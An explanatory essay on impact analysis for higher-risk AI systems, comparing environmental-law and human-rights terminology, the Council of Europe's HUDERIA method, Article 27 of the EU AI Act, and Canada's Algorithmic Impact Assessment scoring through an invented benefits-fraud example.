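# Impact analysis for higher-risk AI systems: direct harms, cascade effects and reversibility

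## What an impact analysis is and the terms it uses

An impact analysis is a written study of what an AI system may do to people, institutions and the environment. An organisation prepares it before putting the system into use and updates it when the system or its surroundings change. Many laws call it an impact assessment. The United States has required similar studies for major federal projects since 1970, and much of the vocabulary that regulators now apply to AI systems comes from those studies or from later work on business and human rights.

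The provider, which develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, may have to write an impact analysis, and so may the deployer, which uses it in its own work. A provider knows how it trained the model and how often the model erred in tests, while a deployer knows which people the output affects and what its staff do with it. Under the EU's AI Act, many deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and providers have a separate duty to assess risks and pass on what they find, as Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) explain in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*.

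An impact analysis is usually required for a higher-risk system, meaning one that a law or policy places in a tier with extra duties because of its use or capabilities. The AI Act considers both, regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by what they can do, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The Act's rules for the listed high-risk uses, which include public benefits, apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

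Tiers of this sort also come from environmental impact assessment. The European Union (2014) sorted projects into two lists in its environmental impact directive. Projects on the first list need an assessment, while officials decide whether the likely effects of those on the second justify one. A farm with more than 3,000 places for fattening pigs is on the first list, and a smaller intensive farm is on the second, along with theme parks and ski lifts. Lists are easy to apply and hard to dispute, but they cover some harmless projects and miss some harmful ones, which is presumably why the directive supplements its size thresholds with case-by-case screening.

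### An invented example

In an invented example, a public agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year and uses a model to check each one for signs of fraud. The model flags 5% of the claims, or 5,000, and the agency stops payment on a flagged claim while an investigator looks into it. A fifth of the flags are wrong, so each year 1,000 households that did nothing wrong lose their payments for eight weeks.

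That comes to 8,000 household-weeks without money. If the wrong flags are spread evenly through the year, about 154 households are without money at any given moment (1,000 × 8 ÷ 52). The same errors amount to 20% of flags or 1% of claims, and an agency that wanted to look good would publish the second figure. Neither percentage describes the effect on a family in its sixth week without money.

### Evaluations, audits and incident reports

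That gap is the main reason to keep an impact analysis separate from a model evaluation. An evaluation measures what a model does on a chosen set of inputs. At the benefits agency, it would show that one flag in five is wrong. The effect of eight weeks without payment on a household depends on its savings, its landlord and how quickly the agency answers letters, none of which a test of the model can measure. The analyst takes the error rate from the evaluation and traces the consequences of those errors.

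An audit compares a system, or the organisation running it, with a standard. If the agency promised in its impact analysis that an investigator would open every flagged case within ten days, an auditor would check the files and count how many were opened on time. An incident report starts with something that has already happened, such as a family losing its payment in March and its flat in May.

The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights make much the same distinction between potential impacts, which companies should prevent or mitigate, and actual impacts, which they should remedy. The principles also treat audits as one tool for checking whether a company's response is working. They call for companies to repeat the assessment before a new activity, before major decisions or changes, when the operating environment shifts, and periodically after that.

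These documents are more useful together. While the AI Act was still a proposal, Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, in *Mandating Human Rights Impacts Assessments in the AI Act*, urged the EU to connect impact assessments with algorithmic audits and with conformity assessments, which check a product against legal requirements. For example, unless someone compares the benefits agency's forecast of 1,000 wrongly stopped payments with the complaints that later arrive, the agency won't know how accurate the forecast was.

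### Words from environmental law

The oldest terms come from the US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on 1 January 1970. Its *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* and the section after it require federal agencies to include "a detailed statement" with proposals for major actions that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover, among other things, "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources".

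People often, and rightly, trace today's interest in reversibility to this clause, but it covers only resources that a project uses up, such as public land flooded by a reservoir, and not harm to people as such. Congress narrowed it further in 2023 by inserting the word "Federal". The clause only requires an agency to record an irreversible loss, and the agency may then go ahead with the project.

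The Council on Environmental Quality, an advisory body in the president's office, sorted effects into kinds in its 1978 regulations, which the act itself had not done. Its *Terminology and Index* (2010) preserves the wording. Direct effects "occur at the same time and place" as the action that causes them. Indirect effects are "later in time or farther removed in distance, but are still reasonably foreseeable". A cumulative impact is what the action adds to other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever takes them, and it can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The council also specified that an agency could not make an effect insignificant by calling the action temporary or by dividing it into small parts.

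The same regulations list five kinds of mitigation, which still work well for software. An agency can avoid an impact by dropping part of the plan, limit the impact, repair the damage, reduce the damage over time through upkeep, or compensate by providing a substitute. The list separates repair from compensation, a distinction that is easy to lose when everything is called a "remedy".

The 1978 definitions no longer bind anyone in the United States. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), a final rule of 8 January, withdrew every version of the council's regulations. The council reasoned that it may have no power to bind other agencies now that the president has revoked the 1977 order the rules were based on. The statute remains in force, and since 2023 it has limited environmental impact statements to "reasonably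 foreseeable" effects. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give those agencies' reviews substantial deference.

These terms are still part of the law in Europe. Under Annex IV of the European Union directive, a developer's report should cover "the direct effects and any indirect, secondary, cumulative" ones, including those that are cross-border, temporary or permanent, and good or bad. Annex III requires officials to weigh "the expected onset, duration, frequency and reversibility of the impact" when they decide whether a project on the second list needs an assessment, but neither annex defines reversibility.

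Two further duties in Annex IV deserve more attention in writing about AI. The developer must describe how the environment would probably change without the project. For the benefits agency, the equivalent is a count of the payments that caseworkers were already stopping by mistake, because only the difference from that count is attributable to the model. The developer must also explain its forecasting methods, the gaps in its knowledge and "the main uncertainties involved". Without this explanation, readers cannot judge how reliable the forecasts are.

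The American definitions from 1978 separate direct from indirect effects by time and distance, which makes sense for a dam but fits software badly. A flag that a server produces on Monday may stop a payment in another city on Friday. Under a literal reading, the missed payment is an indirect effect, though hardly anyone would describe it that way. For AI systems, a better dividing line is whether another harm comes between the system's output and the effect.

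### Words from human-rights practice

Impact analysis takes its terms for how effects spread from environmental law, and its terms for how bad they are for a person from the Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, the severity of an impact depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding method for assessing AI systems, keeps scale and scope but replaces irremediable character with "reversibility".

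The difference between "remediable" and "reversible" matters a little. In the UN principles, remedy includes apologies, compensation and guarantees that the abuse will not happen again, so a harm that nobody can reverse, such as a death, may still have a remedy, such as compensation for the family. An analyst who writes "remediable" in a column headed "reversible" makes such a harm look smaller than it is.

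Under the UN scheme, a company that cannot deal with every impact at once should begin with those that are most severe "or where delayed response would make them irremediable". Irremediability therefore affects both how severe a harm is and how urgently the company should respond. If a household is wrongly flagged, a correction in week two may save the tenancy, but the same correction in week eight restores only the money because the landlord has already found another tenant.

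Two other features of the principles apply to AI. First, severity is relative, so an organisation ranks the impacts it has found against one another and does not need a universal scale of suffering. Second, the relevant risks include those to the people affected as well as those to the organisation. The benefits agency may count a lawsuit against it as a risk, but it cannot count that in place of the families' losses.

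Engineers contributed most of what was left, including "common-cause failure" and "rollback". Put together, and fitted to AI systems, the terms come out like this:

| Term | Meaning | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | A harm that follows from the system's output or action with no further harm in between | A household with a wrong flag loses its payment |
| Cascade effect | A harm that occurs because an earlier harm or failure set it off, in the same person or elsewhere | Without the payment the household misses its rent, and the landlord evicts it |
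| Cumulative effect | A harm that arises when many small effects, or several systems, add up | Separate checks on housing, energy and child benefits each delay a small sum, and together the delays empty a bank account |
| Common-cause failure | Several failures at once from one shared source, with none of them causing the others | Ten agencies use the same model, and a faulty update produces wrong flags at all ten |
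| Severity | How bad a harm is, usually a judgement of its scale (seriousness), scope (how many people, for how long) and reversibility | Food and rent money stops for 1,000 households over eight weeks, and back pay repairs part of the damage |
| Reversibility | How far, how fast and at what cost the people affected can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one | Back pay can arrive within days; a comparable flat may take a year to find |
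| Rollback | The return of a technical system or record to an earlier state, which may leave the harm to people in place | The agency deletes the flag and reinstates last year's model, and the evicted family is still in a hostel |
| Residual harm | What remains after every available correction and remedy | The family has its arrears, an apology and a new flat, and the children have lost a term of school |

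Cascades and common-cause failures are easy to confuse because in both, many things go wrong in a short time, but they need different responses. The agency can interrupt a cascade partway, for instance by sending landlords a letter confirming that the payment is only on hold. If ten agencies share a model with a faulty update, there is no chain to interrupt, so they have to repair the model or stop using it.

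Most people who work on the subject could accept these definitions, but they hold four competing views about what the law should require an organisation to do with them. On the human-rights view, the organisation should list the rights at stake and judge each possible harm to them. On the scoring view, which Canada's federal government follows, it should complete a fixed questionnaire whose score determines its duties. On the systemic-risk view, analysts should trace the pathways by which a system could contribute to large-scale harm. The after-the-fact view favours fewer forecasts and stronger rights for people to have wrong decisions corrected. The four views differ on where direct harm ends and a cascade begins, whether anyone can foresee cascades before deployment, what makes a harm reversible and how to document it, and whether impact analyses change what organisations deploy.

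## The human-rights view: list the rights at stake and judge each harm

The human-rights view starts with the people an AI system can affect and the legal rights they already have. The analyst lists the rights the system could infringe, works out how that would happen, and judges each harm from the position of the person who would suffer it. Savings and accuracy still count, for instance when choosing between two lawful designs, but they cannot justify a serious violation.

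A cost-benefit calculation for the benefits agency shows what worries people who take the human-rights view. Suppose the agency pays each household €250 a week and saves €5,000 on every correct flag. Its 4,000 correct flags save €20 million a year. It withholds €2 million from the 1,000 households with wrong flags and later repays all of it, so on paper those households lose only the interest. At 5% a year and an average delay of about four weeks, that interest is roughly €7,700, far less than the €20 million saved, so the calculation strongly favours the model.

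A more careful economist would also count the evictions. If there are 50 a year and each costs €30,000, the total is €1.5 million, far less than the €20 million the model saves. But spread over ten million taxpayers, the savings come to €2 per person, and nobody's claim to €2 compares with a family's claim to keep its home. Supporters of the human-rights view therefore refuse to let many small gains cancel a severe harm to a few people. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method allows for this by letting a team that combines its ratings take account of effects with "low scope and high gravity", meaning grave harm to a small number of people.

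The sum above leaves out harms that have no price, such as a letter accusing an honest person of fraud, or eight weeks in which nobody will say why the money stopped. A list of rights makes the analyst consider these harms, because it requires an entry for each right, such as non-discrimination, data protection and the right to an effective remedy.

The organisation also does not choose which rights are on the list. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) describes how earlier AI ethics codes gave developers little practical guidance and left companies plenty of room to fit the values to their business interests. Rights, by contrast, are set out in statutes, and courts have spent decades ruling on what counts as a breach.

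### How HUDERIA works

HUDERIA is the most fully developed method that takes the human-rights view. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and a first set of detailed resources a year later. HUDERIA is not binding, and the Council of Europe does not intend it even as an aid to interpreting its own AI treaty. Users may change the order of the four elements or use only some of them.

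The work normally begins with a context-based risk analysis. The team records the system's purpose, its parts and data, the degree of human intervention, the people it may affect and the division of responsibilities. It then looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. These can arise from the setting where the organisation uses the system, its design and development, or its deployment.

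At the benefits agency, the setting is itself a risk factor because the model influences whether families have money for food. The design adds another if the training data come from past investigations, because those records reflect whom investigators chose to check as well as who cheated. The most important risk factor is the deployment, because the agency stops the payment before anyone has looked at the flag.

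Next, the team makes a first estimate of scale, scope, reversibility and probability for each right and each affected group. In its examples of size, the Council classes a tool that filters 10,000 job applicants a year as "moderate" and one covering 1.2 million health insurance customers as "large", so the agency's 100,000 claims fall somewhere in between.

The analysis ends with triage, in which the team decides how much further work the system needs. The process can end here if the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, and it ends here if the team rejects the system as incompatible with human rights.

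During triage the team also considers the "zero questions", which concern whether to build or use the system at all:

- Is AI appropriate for this problem, or would existing technology and processes do better, given the risk that AI adds?
- How far will the system meet the deployer's needs?
- Will its effects fall fairly across the groups it touches?
- Are there enough good, representative data to make it safe and effective?
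- Does the organisation have the people and money to reduce the risks?
- How could someone misuse it, including by taking it beyond its intended purpose?

The question about existing processes is probably the most useful of these and the easiest to skip. If caseworkers used to stop 400 payments a year by mistake, the model adds 600 wrongful stops. The agency then has to explain why a simple cross-check against wage records would not have caught the same fraud with fewer mistakes.

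The zero questions fit poorly with the theory behind them, though. They are meant to help a team decide whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, and supporters of the human-rights view distrust that kind of weighing. HUDERIA also includes a separate test of whether using the system is incompatible with respect for human rights, but it gives no steps for applying that test. An agency whose system saves €20 million could easily pass the zero questions and never seriously attempt the other test. An organisation that accepts the human-rights view should probably test for incompatibility first and weigh benefits only for the systems that pass.

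The next step, stakeholder engagement, is optional even within HUDERIA. The team identifies who is most at risk, who is most vulnerable and who has least influence over the design. Team members then consider how their own education, income and workplace may limit what they notice. After that, they set objectives for the engagement, choose a method and carry it out.

The self-examination is useful here because officials with salaries and savings may think of eight weeks without income as an inconvenience. A tenants' adviser will know in which week local landlords start sending notices.

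After gathering these views, the team carries out the risk and impact assessment itself. It first works out how each harm could occur, then rates the same four variables more carefully. For scale, the team considers who would suffer the harm most gravely, so it assesses a household with a diabetic child separately from a household with savings. The team may estimate probability from data, judgement or both. Reversibility can differ between groups because some people need more help to recover.

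The Council's definition of scope includes the level of exposure, which is the share of a group that the system harms. Its example is people on low incomes and a model that allocates public benefits. Suppose that 8,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims come from people with irregular earnings, and that 400 of the 1,000 wrong flags fall on them. Their exposure is 5%. For everyone else it is 600 out of 92,000, or about 0.65%, so irregular earners face nearly eight times the risk, a difference that the overall error rate would not show.

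The team also assesses cumulative and knock-on effects under scope. It considers whether the system could add to wider harm when it runs alongside similar systems, and whether it could reinforce long-standing disadvantages in ways that create knock-on effects. These questions are useful, but scope is an odd place for them because it covers how many people are affected and for how long, while a cascade often changes the kind of harm. If a missed payment leads to an eviction, a team that follows the headings literally would extend the duration of the missed payment from eight weeks to perhaps a year, and the loss of a home would appear as a longer delay. It is safer to list the eviction as a separate harm under housing, with its own rating.

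HUDERIA partly makes up for this in the mitigation plan, where the team maps how the harms depend on one another, but by then the team has already rated them. A team that mapped these dependencies first would probably rate several of the harms differently.

For the plan, the Council ranks four options from most to least preferred: avoid the harm, mitigate it, restore the people affected, or compensate them. The ranking resembles the American list of 1978 but has a firmer order of preference. The agency could avoid most of the harm by continuing to pay until an investigator has examined the flag. It could mitigate the harm by writing to tell landlords that the payment is only on hold. Back pay and help in finding a flat count as restoration, and money for a child's lost term of school counts as compensation.

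If investigations still take eight weeks, avoiding the harm means paying 4,000 fraudulent claims for eight weeks longer. This costs the agency €8 million unless it recovers the money, and leaves it with €12 million of its savings. On a cost-benefit analysis, it isn't worth spending €8 million to prevent evictions valued at €1.5 million. HUDERIA ranks the same option first, and the agency needs a reason to reject it. The economist can fairly reply that €8 million might protect more families if spent on hostel places or rent support. Cutting investigations to two weeks would narrow the disagreement, because avoidance would then cost €2 million plus the wages of the extra investigators.

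The finished plan should set out who does what and how people can obtain a remedy. The team then keeps the assessment under review until the organisation retires the system. For example, if the legislature changed how part-time earnings count towards a benefit, ordinary claims would stop resembling those in the training data, and last year's estimate of how many claims the system wrongly flags would no longer be reliable.

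### What Article 27 requires

The European Union put a much shorter version of this into law. As Mantelero recounts, the European Parliament secured the fundamental rights impact assessment in negotiations over a Commission proposal that emphasised rights but failed to build them properly into its risk model. The AI Act is still mainly a product safety law, and on his reading the legislator settled for "acceptable" risk, allowing some side effects for people in return for the future benefits of investment in AI. Someone with a strict human-rights view would object to that trade-off in principle.

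The duty applies to public bodies that deploy AI, to private deployers that provide public services, and to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It covers the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, except critical infrastructure. The benefits agency therefore has to comply, but a private employer that screens job applicants with AI is usually exempt, even though recruitment is on the list.

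The Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, an annotated copy of the provision, lists six items. The right-hand column shows how the agency might answer them.

| Item | What the deployer must describe | The benefits agency's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | The model checks every claim; a flag stops the payment and opens an investigation |
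| (b) | The period and frequency of use | Every working day for five years |
| (c) | The categories of people and groups that its use is likely to affect | Claimants and their dependants, with irregular earners as a separate group |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to those people, taking account of the provider's information | Each year 1,000 households wrongly lose eight weeks of payments, and some of them lose their homes |
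| (e) | How it will put human oversight into practice, according to the instructions for use | An investigator reviews every flag, after the payment has stopped |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms | Back pay within three days of a correction, a named official in charge, a telephone line for complaints |

Filling in the table is useful in itself. Anyone who reads the answer to item (e) can see that the human arrives too late.

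But the agency could comply with much less. Item (d) calls for "specific risks of harm", and Article 27 mentions neither cascades nor reversibility, although both ideas appear elsewhere in the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, includes a general definition of risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but no definition of severity. If the agency wrote under item (d) that some claimants may experience payment delays, it would be hard to identify a requirement it had violated.

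Article 27 requires the deployer to finish the assessment before first use, update it when something in it changes, and report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It does not require the deployer to consult the people affected, or to change or abandon a plan because of what the assessment reveals.

In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. It is sensible to reuse the description of the model, but risky to reuse the analysis of consequences, because these depend on local conditions. For example, if a benefits agency in a city where tenants wait a year for a home reused an assessment from a town with empty flats, the error rate would be the same but far more families would end up in hostels.

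### What changed in July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 but left all six items unchanged. Its only changes to Article 27 are to paragraph 4, on overlap with data protection law, and paragraph 5, on the official template, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

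Many deployers already have to write a data protection impact assessment for the same system. Under the old wording, if that document already met one of the duties, the rights assessment had to "complement" it. Deployers may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy the relevant parts into the rights assessment, and the official template must allow for this where relevant.

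That saves work. Much of the early part of the 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a form that combines the two assessments, describes the project, the AI system and the organisations involved, and nobody should have to write this out twice. But deployers may also copy the analysis of harm, and Mantelero has argued that data protection assessments do not fully capture the effects of AI on other rights. At the benefits agency, a specialist in personal data might cover access to claimants' records in detail but say little about what happens when claimants pay their rent late.

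The amendment also postponed Article 27 by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Article 27 does not apply to systems that are high-risk only because they are part of such products. In the recitals, the European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive.

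For the benefits agency, the rule on older systems matters more. If the agency starts using its model before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes the design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. At 1,000 wrong flags a year, about 2,700 households would lose their payments in the 32 months between those dates. The rule also gives an agency that wants to avoid the paperwork a good reason to start using its model early, which conflicts with the law's aim of making agencies consider harms in advance.

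The official template is still a draft. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI regulation, prepared it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Public feedback is open until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans to offer it as an online tool. The draft is structured around the six items, so any requirements on cascades or reversibility in the final template will depend on how the AI Office interprets "specific risks of harm" in item (d).

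### Can anyone rate harms or rank rights?

This assessment depends on judging how serious each harm is, and people can disagree about that in good faith. One analyst might rate eight weeks without income as high severity because the money is eventually repaid, while another might rate it very high because some families will not recover. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA does not resolve such disagreements, and it lets users combine the four variables through a calculation, a matrix, rules or qualitative judgement. Two agencies could therefore follow the guidance faithfully, with the same model and facts, and reach opposite conclusions.

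Ranking rights against one another is harder still. Human-rights lawyers generally decline to say, for example, whether a false accusation of fraud is worse than an empty bank account, because they regard rights as indivisible. A sceptic might object that the ratings are meaningless if rights cannot be compared, and that if they can be, the agency might as well do the cost-benefit calculation openly.

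Mantelero called the design of models for assessing risks to rights the "elephant in the room" of the AI Act, and in 2024 he proposed the main elements of a template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded research projects. The Commission's research department published it as advice, not as official guidance. Researchers first plan the assessment, set its limits and identify the risks, and then analyse and manage them. The note includes a worked case and a chapter on participation.

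The method for EU-funded researchers avoids the ranking problem by having them assess each right separately, using one four-level scale for likelihood and another for severity (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). It uses no numeric scores and does not average across rights.

The ban on averaging does most of the work. Suppose the agency scored four rights from 1 to 4 and gave them 1, 1, 1 and 4. The average is 1.75, a comfortable figure for a system that does the worst possible damage to one right. Without numbers, nobody can perform this trick. Applied to the agency, with invented ratings, the method would give something like this:

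| Right | What could happen | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | A wrong flag stops the household's payment for eight weeks | Very high | High |
| Housing | The household misses its rent and the landlord evicts it | Medium | Very high |
| Non-discrimination | Irregular earners receive wrong flags at nearly eight times the rate of other claimants | Very high | High |
| Effective remedy | A claimant learns the reason for the flag too late to contest it | High | High |
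| Personal data | Staff see more of a claimant's records than they need | Low | Medium |

The agency can act on this table without deciding whether housing matters more than data protection. It must address evictions because of what the housing row contains, and the mild entry for personal data doesn't offset that. This answers the sceptic's dilemma well, because a rating can guide action on one right without putting all rights on a common scale.

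Listing the rights separately doesn't remove the need for ranking, because budgets are limited. If the agency can afford either faster investigations or a better complaints service this year, it has to choose, and the table doesn't show which to pick. HUDERIA advises setting priorities by the relative probability and severity of the impacts, which means ranking harms, if not the rights themselves. A remedy for one harm can also worsen another. To protect tenancies, the agency might collect rent records from every claimant, which would increase the harm listed in the personal data row.

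The complaint about subjectivity is harder to answer. Words such as "high" avoid the false precision of a score of 3.7, but two analysts can still pick different words. Defenders can fairly reply that the cost-benefit sum has the same weakness, though less visibly, because someone had to decide that an eviction costs €30,000. Written reasons help because they give a reader something to dispute, as in "high, because back pay arrives within eight weeks". A second reader also helps. Mantelero provides separate questionnaires for researchers assessing their own project and for the reviewers who check it, whereas Article 27 only obliges a deployer to send its results to an authority.

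Software will probably spread this style of assessment faster than guidance will. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan data protection authority has released a free desktop program in which deployers rate four risk indicators for each affected right. A shared program gives assessments the same format and makes them easier to compare, but two users may still disagree about how serious the same harm is.

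A regulator could measure how much teams' ratings differ by giving ten teams the same case file. According to the European Commission, the AI Office is recruiting deployers to test its draft template, and each will apply it to one of its own systems. The test should show which questions confuse people, but not whether two teams assessing the same system would agree.

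## The scoring view: a questionnaire that sets the duties

Under the human-rights view, two careful teams may rate the same eviction differently. Supporters of the scoring view want to rely less on the team's judgement. An official would answer a fixed set of questions, each answer would carry a set number of points, and the total would determine what the organisation must do before it uses the system.

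Canada's federal departments have had to work this way since April 2020. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, requires them to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines such decisions as any that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. The benefits agency would therefore have to comply if it were a Canadian federal department.

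Scoring requires few resources. Version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* has about 80 questions and takes "at least 35 minutes". The current version has 106 questions. Collecting the facts takes far longer than entering them, but a small department without a human-rights lawyer can still finish the questionnaire.

Departments also publish their results in the same format. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the employment and transport agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have all used the questionnaire. A journalist who wants to know why one of them explains its decisions and another doesn't can compare the two forms.

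The main attraction of scoring is probably that the duties follow automatically from the score. A department that scores 60% cannot negotiate away the requirement that a human make the final decision, and it can learn this before it spends anything on software. The weights are also public. In the tool's published code, the Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*, each answer's label includes its points, so anyone who thinks a weight is wrong can point to the number.

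### How Canada counts the points

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, divides 65 risk questions into six areas. The last column of the table below gives invented scores for the benefits agency.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | The benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
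| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 36 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 98 |

The agency's 98 points are 58% of the maximum, which puts its project at Level III (high impact). Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26% to 50%, Level III covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers anything above that.

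Data questions can contribute up to 55 points and impact questions up to 52, so a department's handling of data can count slightly more than the system's effects. The impact questions cover effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment, how long those effects last, and whether they are reversible.

The Government of Canada published a draft of the current questionnaire in autumn 2024 as *Modifications du texte de l'outil d'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique* (2024). One question suits the benefits agency well because it asks how badly the system affects people it wrongly includes or excludes. The next asks whether the system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs outweighs that effect. Supporters of the human-rights view would resist that comparison.

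The draft covers cascade effects in less depth. It includes a question on whether the department has considered and managed downstream effects, but the question applies only if tests have found that the system performs worse for some groups of clients. If the agency found no such gap, it would skip the question, and an official who wanted to mention evictions would have to use a box for explanations.

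A further 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department is doing about the risks. Consultation accounts for 10 of those points. The other 67 are for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, such as audit trails, a process for challenging decisions and the removal of names from records.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, when they publish the final version. After that, they must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

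### What each level requires

The Government of Canada amended the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sets the duties, on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table follows the government's 2024 draft of those amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and also draws on its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* for the number of reviewers.

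| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two, with separate reports |
| Explanation | A general account, published online | Also reasons for each client who is refused | As Level II | As Level II |
| Study of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | How to use and explain the system | As Level I | Also technical training, repeated | As Level III |
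| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, who runs the department | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, including getting legal advice, monitoring outcomes and telling clients how to challenge a decision. The line between Levels II and III matters most for the people affected, because a human has to make the final decision at Level III and above.

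Even that may not help the agency's claimants. The model stops the payment on day one and an investigator rules on the claim in week eight, so the agency could argue that a human makes the final decision. The draft also calls for "clearly defined human involvement" during the process, which gives a reviewer grounds to object. But a rule that explicitly covered suspending a payment would be much harder to evade.

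Each level also has a written definition. Before the 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* described Level I effects as often "reversible and brief", Level II effects as "likely reversible and short-term", Level III effects as ones that "can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing", and Level IV effects as "irreversible and perpetual".

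The 2024 draft keeps this sequence almost word for word, apart from small changes such as "potentially ongoing" at Level III. It also adds two considerations at each level: the context (the clients, the type of decision and the technology) and the risk from the data.

The tool's explanation changed in the same direction. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* told departments that reversibility and expected duration distinguish the levels. The current edition lists both among several factors that affect the level, alongside context and data. This is more accurate, because reversibility never had as much weight in the scoring as the old wording suggested.

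The score assigns the level, not the definitions, so a project with irreversible effects and a score of 40% goes to Level II, whose definition describes effects as likely reversible. Under the guide to peer review, reviewers should check the answers and confirm the level, but the guide has no rule for cases where every answer is correct and the level still looks wrong.

### The 15% deduction

If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77 on the current form), the tool takes 15% off its raw score. The agency's 98 points would then fall to 83.3 (98 × 0.85), or 49% of the maximum. That is Level II, at which the model could make decisions alone.

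The 15% deduction applies to the department's raw score, not to the 169-point maximum. One example is Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for a prototype assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay problems. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, with a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. Its raw score was 54 and its current score was 46, which matches 54 × 0.85 after rounding. It had 37 mitigation points and needed 36.8, so with one point fewer it would have received no deduction. The deduction did not change the impact level, because both scores fall in Level II.

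The deduction lowers a project by at most one level, and only if its raw score is just above a boundary. Raw scores between roughly 86 and 100 drop from Level III to Level II, and those between about 129 and 149 drop from Level IV to Level III. A department can earn the deduction without any points for consultation, since the other measures are worth 67 points and the threshold is 62. The agency, for example, could qualify without asking any claimants or tenants' advisers what happens when payments stop.

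The deduction for mitigation helps set the impact level when a department completes the form. The Secretariat tells departments that carrying out the measures required at that level "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". Only a new assessment with updated information can lower the level.

In practice, the mitigation questions and the duties are less separate than they sound. Both cover reasons for decisions, and every department has to complete the form again before launch. Suppose the agency starts at Level III with 98 points, builds the explanations and audit trails it had planned, and reaches 62 mitigation points on the second form. It ends at Level II and no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Good records and clear letters are useful, but they don't replace having a person review the file before the agency stops someone's rent money.

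A better rule would limit which duties the deduction can relax. The deduction could shorten the training or allow a more junior official to approve the system, but a human would still make the decision wherever the raw score required it.

### How much an irreversible harm counts

On its form, Public Services and Procurement Canada answered the question "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" with "Likely reversible", which added 2 points. To the next question, "How long will impacts from the decision last?", it answered that they would most likely be brief, which added 1 point. The 2024 draft keeps both questions.

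The department justified its answer by explaining that staff can amend an incorrect transaction. An amendment corrects the record, but the form had no separate question about the employee who went without pay in the meantime.

The completed form doesn't show how many points "irreversible" scores. On the questions about rights and health, "little to no impact" scores 1 and "moderate impact" scores 2, which suggests a scale from 1 to 4. If reversibility uses the same scale, "irreversible" scores 4, three points more than the mildest answer.

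The answer on reversibility can change the score by up to three points, or 1.8% of the current maximum of 169. The answer on duration could account for another three, bringing the two together to 3.6%, while each level spans about 25%. If the benefits agency changed its answer from "irreversible" to the mildest option, its total would fall from 98 to 95, or 56% of the maximum, and the project would remain at Level III. With the deduction, it would be at Level II under either answer.

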